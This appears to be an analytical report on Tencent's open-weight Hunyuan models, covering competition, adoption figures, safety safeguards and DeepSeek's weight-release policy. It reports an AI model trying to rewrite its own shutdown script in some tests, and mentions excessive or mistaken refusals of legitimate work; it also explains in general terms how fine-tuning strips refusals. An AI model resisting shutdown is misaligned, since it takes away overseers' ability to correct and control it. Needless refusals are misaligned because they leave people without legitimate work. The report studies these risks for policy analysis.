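Tencent's own borrowing is the best evidence that sharing spreads technology. Tencent credits DeepSeek and GLM, a model family from the Chinese company Z.ai, with inspiring the way Hy4 preview uses earlier text. The team had hesitated for a long time between two designs, according to Eastmoney's *“像赌一把全押” 腾讯姚顺雨领衔混元开源后的一场深夜问答* (2026), a report on a question-and-answer session with the developers. With the same amount of memory, one design gave better answers but needed far more computation. DeepSeek had published a technique called sparse attention, in which a model uses selected parts of the text instead of all of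 it. This reduced the computation enough for Tencent to choose the design that gave better answers.

Tencent borrowed a published method. A company can publish its methods without releasing its weights, but releasing them too lets outsiders check that the method works and build on the finished model.

### Feedback from outside users

When Tencent released Hy4 preview in August 2026, the team wrote that it "would rather ship early and hear what breaks", and that Hy3 had become much better this way.

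Yao Shunyu had explained the reasoning on 5 June, in a public conversation with Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business. In the transcript, Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey* (2026), Yao argued that developers can easily tune a model to public benchmarks until its scores no longer reflect how well it works. Benchmark questions are usually long, precise and asked once, whereas real users type a vague sentence or two and then ask follow-up questions. A preview therefore exposes basic faults that benchmarks miss, and Tencent can fix them before releasing the official version.

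Yao was talking about previews in general and did not mention weights. Tencent could get most of this feedback from its own chatbot, where it can see what people ask and how the model replies. People who run downloaded weights on their own computers send Tencent nothing unless they choose to give feedback. Yao's argument therefore supports releasing a model early more than it supports releasing the weights.

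Some feedback does depend on the weights. On 21 November 2026 Yao and the team spent two hours answering questions on a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. *姚顺雨拒绝想太久* (2026), from the Chinese publication 字母榜, described an exchange about Hy4 flash. A user asked Tencent to reduce the share of parameters the model uses for each token. A researcher replied that this might not help in a data centre, where processors often have computing power to spare. The user pointed out that home machines are limited by how fast they can read parameters from memory, so using fewer parameters per token makes the model faster. The researcher accepted the distinction and said Tencent would design its models for personal devices differently.

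Tencent probably would not have learned this from its own apps, because they run the model in Tencent's data centres. The team also said it was planning a model for graphics cards with 24 GB of memory and adapting Hunyuan to llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally.

### Choice of models, including a rival's

At Davos in January 2026, Tong argued that customers want a choice of models. The argument assumes that no single model suits every task and budget, and that businesses dislike depending on one supplier. It is mainly a reason for Tencent's cloud to offer models from many companies. It supports releasing Hunyuan's weights only to the extent that some customers want to run the model themselves. A hospital might want to, for example, if it cannot send patient records to an outside server.

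Tencent had already applied the idea to its own products. In February 2025 it added DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to its chatbot Yuanbao, alongside Hunyuan. DeepSeek had released R1 under the MIT licence, so Tencent could run it on its own servers without paying DeepSeek or asking permission. In March Yuanbao briefly overtook DeepSeek's app in Apple's Chinese download chart.

This shows that by giving its weights away, a company risks letting a rival with a larger audience put the model into its own app and keep the users. Under the community licence, a company as large as Alibaba would have had to ask Tencent before doing this with Hunyuan, but it can do so freely with Hy3 and Hy4.

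Yao's view of competition suggests why Tencent might accept that risk. He told Tong that as models get better at handling complicated input, a company's advantage often depends on having that input, meaning knowledge of what a user is doing or access to a business's information. He thought Tencent had a huge advantage there. Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026) had reported in January that he wanted Tencent's models to put users' context, such as their chat history, ahead of benchmark scores. If he is right, a rival that copies Hy3 gets the model without the conversations and documents that make it useful inside Tencent's products. Yao was explaining why he had joined Tencent, so applying his reasoning to open weights is an inference.

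The way Tencent distributes its models also suggests a commercial motive. On the day it released the weights of Hy4 preview, it offered the model in Yuanbao, in its office assistant WorkBuddy and in its programming tool CodeBuddy. TechNode reported that WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy users got two weeks of free access, and that developers could pay for access through Tencent Cloud or OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Few people can run a model with 770 billion parameters, so a developer who likes it will probably pay a host for access. Tencent earns that money only if it is cheaper or more convenient than other hosts, which may sell access to the same weights without paying Tencent a fee.

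Having its own model, even a closed one, also protects Tencent if DeepSeek raises its prices or stops publishing weights. Releasing Hunyuan's weights additionally attracts the attention of developers who already have good alternatives. Eastmoney noted that people on Reddit compared Hunyuan with Qwen and with Kimi, the model family of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One user said he would have a reason to leave Qwen if Hunyuan explained things more clearly.

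In Tencent's own evaluations, Hy4 preview scored only slightly higher than GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. In a blind test, 163 Tencent experts compared answers to 203 engineering tasks and gave Hy4 preview an average of 2.99, against 2.92 for GLM 5.3. In a separate comparison with Kimi K3, the scores were 2.99 and 2.94. The lead was tiny even though the judges worked for Tencent, which may have chosen tasks that suit its model. A developer choosing between such similar models has little reason to accept a more restrictive licence.

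Tencent also competes by building smaller models than its rivals. A Reddit user asked why it had stopped at about 700 billion parameters when ByteDance and Moonshot seemed to be heading for 3 to 5 trillion. The team answered that Hy3 and Hy4 had shown that smaller models could beat larger ones and cost less. Smaller models are also easier for outsiders to download and run, so this strategy suits open weights.

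### What the adoption figures show

Tencent reported that its Hunyuan3D models had passed 3 million downloads by November 2025. Those downloads all came before the switch to Apache 2.0, so a restrictive licence did not prevent wide interest. The number of users is probably much smaller, because one person may download several versions and automated systems may fetch the same files repeatedly.

The figure is weak evidence of how Tencent competes with DeepSeek and Qwen, which are best known for language models. For scale, Alibaba claimed more than 600 million downloads for Qwen in September 2025, and by late that year Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. The language models Tencent released between Hunyuan-Large and Hy3 preview were all smaller ones, such as Hunyuan-A13B, while its rivals built up a following.

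Tencent also reported that daily token use had risen twenty-fold after it released Hy3 preview. That model was still under the restrictive licence, so the rise is not evidence of what Apache 2.0 achieved. The count also included Tencent's own products. In May 2026, according to 字母榜, Tencent told investors that 131 of its products used Hy3 preview. If Tencent moved a busy app from DeepSeek's model to its own, Hunyuan's token use would jump even if no outside developer adopted it. Use by agents could also raise the count, because they work through a task in many steps and use far more tokens than a chatbot giving a short answer.

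Token counts have another weakness as evidence for openness. Tencent can count the tokens its own servers process, but not those processed by a copy running on someone's desktop. In November 2026 TechNode reported Tencent's claim that Hy4 flash had processed more than 50 trillion tokens on its first day. If that day was 16 November, when the model reached Tencent's apps, nobody outside the company had the weights yet.

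Tencent's figures so far show that its models are popular in its own products and that many people download its 3D tools, but not that opening the weights caused either. Better evidence would be the number of outside companies that build on the weights, or Hunyuan's share of use on services that host many developers' models, measured before and after July 2026.

### The safety objection

The main objection to open weights is that a developer cannot take them back once they are released. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to govern such models, adds that users can bypass the built-in safeguards by training the model further or wording their requests cleverly.

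Near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by rewarding refusals, but the model still contains the dangerous knowledge. Someone with the weights can largely remove the refusals by training the model on a fairly small set of examples in which it complies. Tencent also cannot filter requests to a downloaded copy. When it moved to Apache 2.0, it gave up the Acceptable Use Policy for Hy3 and Hy4, so their licence no longer forbids using them to write malware, although the law may.

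Some open models rarely refuse harmful requests, even before anyone retrains them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that in tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or potentially harmful biology. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

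### Tencent's safeguards for Hy4

Tencent tried to keep some dangerous knowledge out of Hy4 by limiting its cybersecurity training data to defensive material, Reuters reported in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). The company filtered out content on writing exploits (programs that turn a software flaw into an attack), reverse engineering and penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Chang (2026) reported in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that the limits were also meant to reduce the risk of harmful biological research. Moonshot had restricted its newest model's offensive cyber abilities a month earlier.

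This answers part of the objection. Retraining removes refusals easily because the model already has the skill it is refusing to use. If the model never learned the skill, an attacker has to teach it, which takes suitable data, computing power and expertise. But much of the filtered material is public, and a model that programs well may work out some of it unaided. A criminal group with money could probably restore what Tencent left out, but an amateur would find it much harder.

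At the launch, Tencent said it had removed Hy4's hacking abilities and kept the defensive ones, according to BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026). On Reddit, the team said that in its tests Hy4 was strong at finding software flaws and relatively weak at exploiting them. The Reddit description is more modest and easier to believe. It still leaves a risk, because finding a flaw is the first step in many attacks and an attacker could use another model for the rest.

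A Reddit user asked whether Hy4 would refuse legitimate requests from security engineers, who analyse malware and investigate break-ins. The team admitted that it still had to reduce mistaken refusals. Hy4 evidently relies on refusals, which retraining can remove, as well as on filtered data.

Tencent said Hy4 was far below the high-risk level in biology because it could not turn basic knowledge into instructions that someone could follow in a laboratory. This is a reasonable test, since textbooks already contain the basic knowledge. However, Tencent did the evaluation itself, and the released model's performance does not establish what it could do after an expert trained it on laboratory protocols.

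Tencent published Hy4's weights 16 days after the launch, along with a safety evaluation card. The evaluation may have caused some of the delay, though preparing a model for outside software also takes time.

The delay could have prevented only limited harm, because anyone who wanted to remove the safeguards could have started in August with Hy4 preview, which has the same stated size. The preview's model card lists overlong reasoning and excessive checking among the model's known problems and has no section on safety tests. Delaying the finished Hy4 withheld only what Tencent had added since August, such as image and video input and better performance on long tasks. The improvement on long tasks could matter for security, since breaking into a network usually takes many steps.

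### Yao on biology and closed models

According to BigGo Finance, Yao warned at a science symposium shortly before 9 November 2026 that AI's cyber and biological abilities would become strong enough to cause real harm. He expected AI to speed up drug development but also raise the risk of bioweapons and new pandemics. He said all Chinese companies and all open-source developers had to take this seriously. He also thought the gap between Chinese and American models was not large, so Chinese developers could not leave the problem to American ones.

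Yao still defended openness, arguing that China's approach can help strengthen defences. BigGo Finance presents this as a reply to American companies such as Anthropic, which it says argue that the most advanced models must stay closed. But Anthropic said in a July 2026 statement that it had not called for a ban on open weights and wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

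The disagreement is mainly about whether defenders gain as much from a powerful model as attackers do. In cybersecurity they might, because a company can use an open model to search its own code for flaws without sending the code to anyone, and can often fix what it finds within days. Anthropic's statement raises the concern that biology is different. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case, a delay that giving everyone the same model would not remove.

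Yao thought biological abilities might be harder to manage than cyber ones, so his defence of openness is weakest on biological risk. Hy4 can be safe to release if Tencent is right that it is weak in biology, but that argument will not cover a later model that is good at it.

In early November, Tencent joined Huawei, Alibaba and others in drafting a safety report for China's World Internet Conference. The report similarly warned that AI's growing ability to help design pathogens could create major risks to public health.

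### DeepSeek's rules for releasing weights

DeepSeek went further than Tencent on 3 December 2026 by publishing a general policy on which models it will release. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model now needs one approval to run on DeepSeek's servers and a separate one before the company releases its weights. DeepSeek will compare each model with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

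| Level | Ability in an area of risk | Condition for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, below the leading closed ones | Risk analysis, safeguards, tests without filters and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Ethics committee approval and a documented safety margin below critical thresholds |

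Before releasing any weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters that protect it online. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, recently found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. People who download the weights can also retrain the model, which is a harder test than switching the filters off.

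Comparing a model with existing open models is sensible because releasing a weaker model adds little danger when a stronger one is already available. But the standard loosens whenever any company releases a more capable model. An unchanged DeepSeek model could drop from L2 in October to L1 in November because Moonshot or Tencent had published a stronger one. If several companies followed the same rule, each could cite another's release to justify its own. The L3 condition is more robust because it also requires a margin below a critical level of danger. DeepSeek leaves these decisions to expert judgement, sets no fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis.

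Tencent's measures for Hy4 apply only to that model. In its launch statement, the company committed to "a more responsible approach to model training, open-sourcing, and release", but the statement does not specify what result would lead it to withhold weights. DeepSeek's policy is at least clear that a model can be good enough to run on the company's own servers even if releasing its weights would be too dangerous.

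The Chinese government could also make this decision for both companies. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

Tencent has left open whether it will keep publishing its models' weights. When a Reddit user asked whether it would still do so if it built the most powerful AI in the world, the team said only that it was staying with open source at the present stage. Yicai Global's *Tencent's Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026) reports that Tencent expects the next Hunyuan model to be much larger than Hy4.
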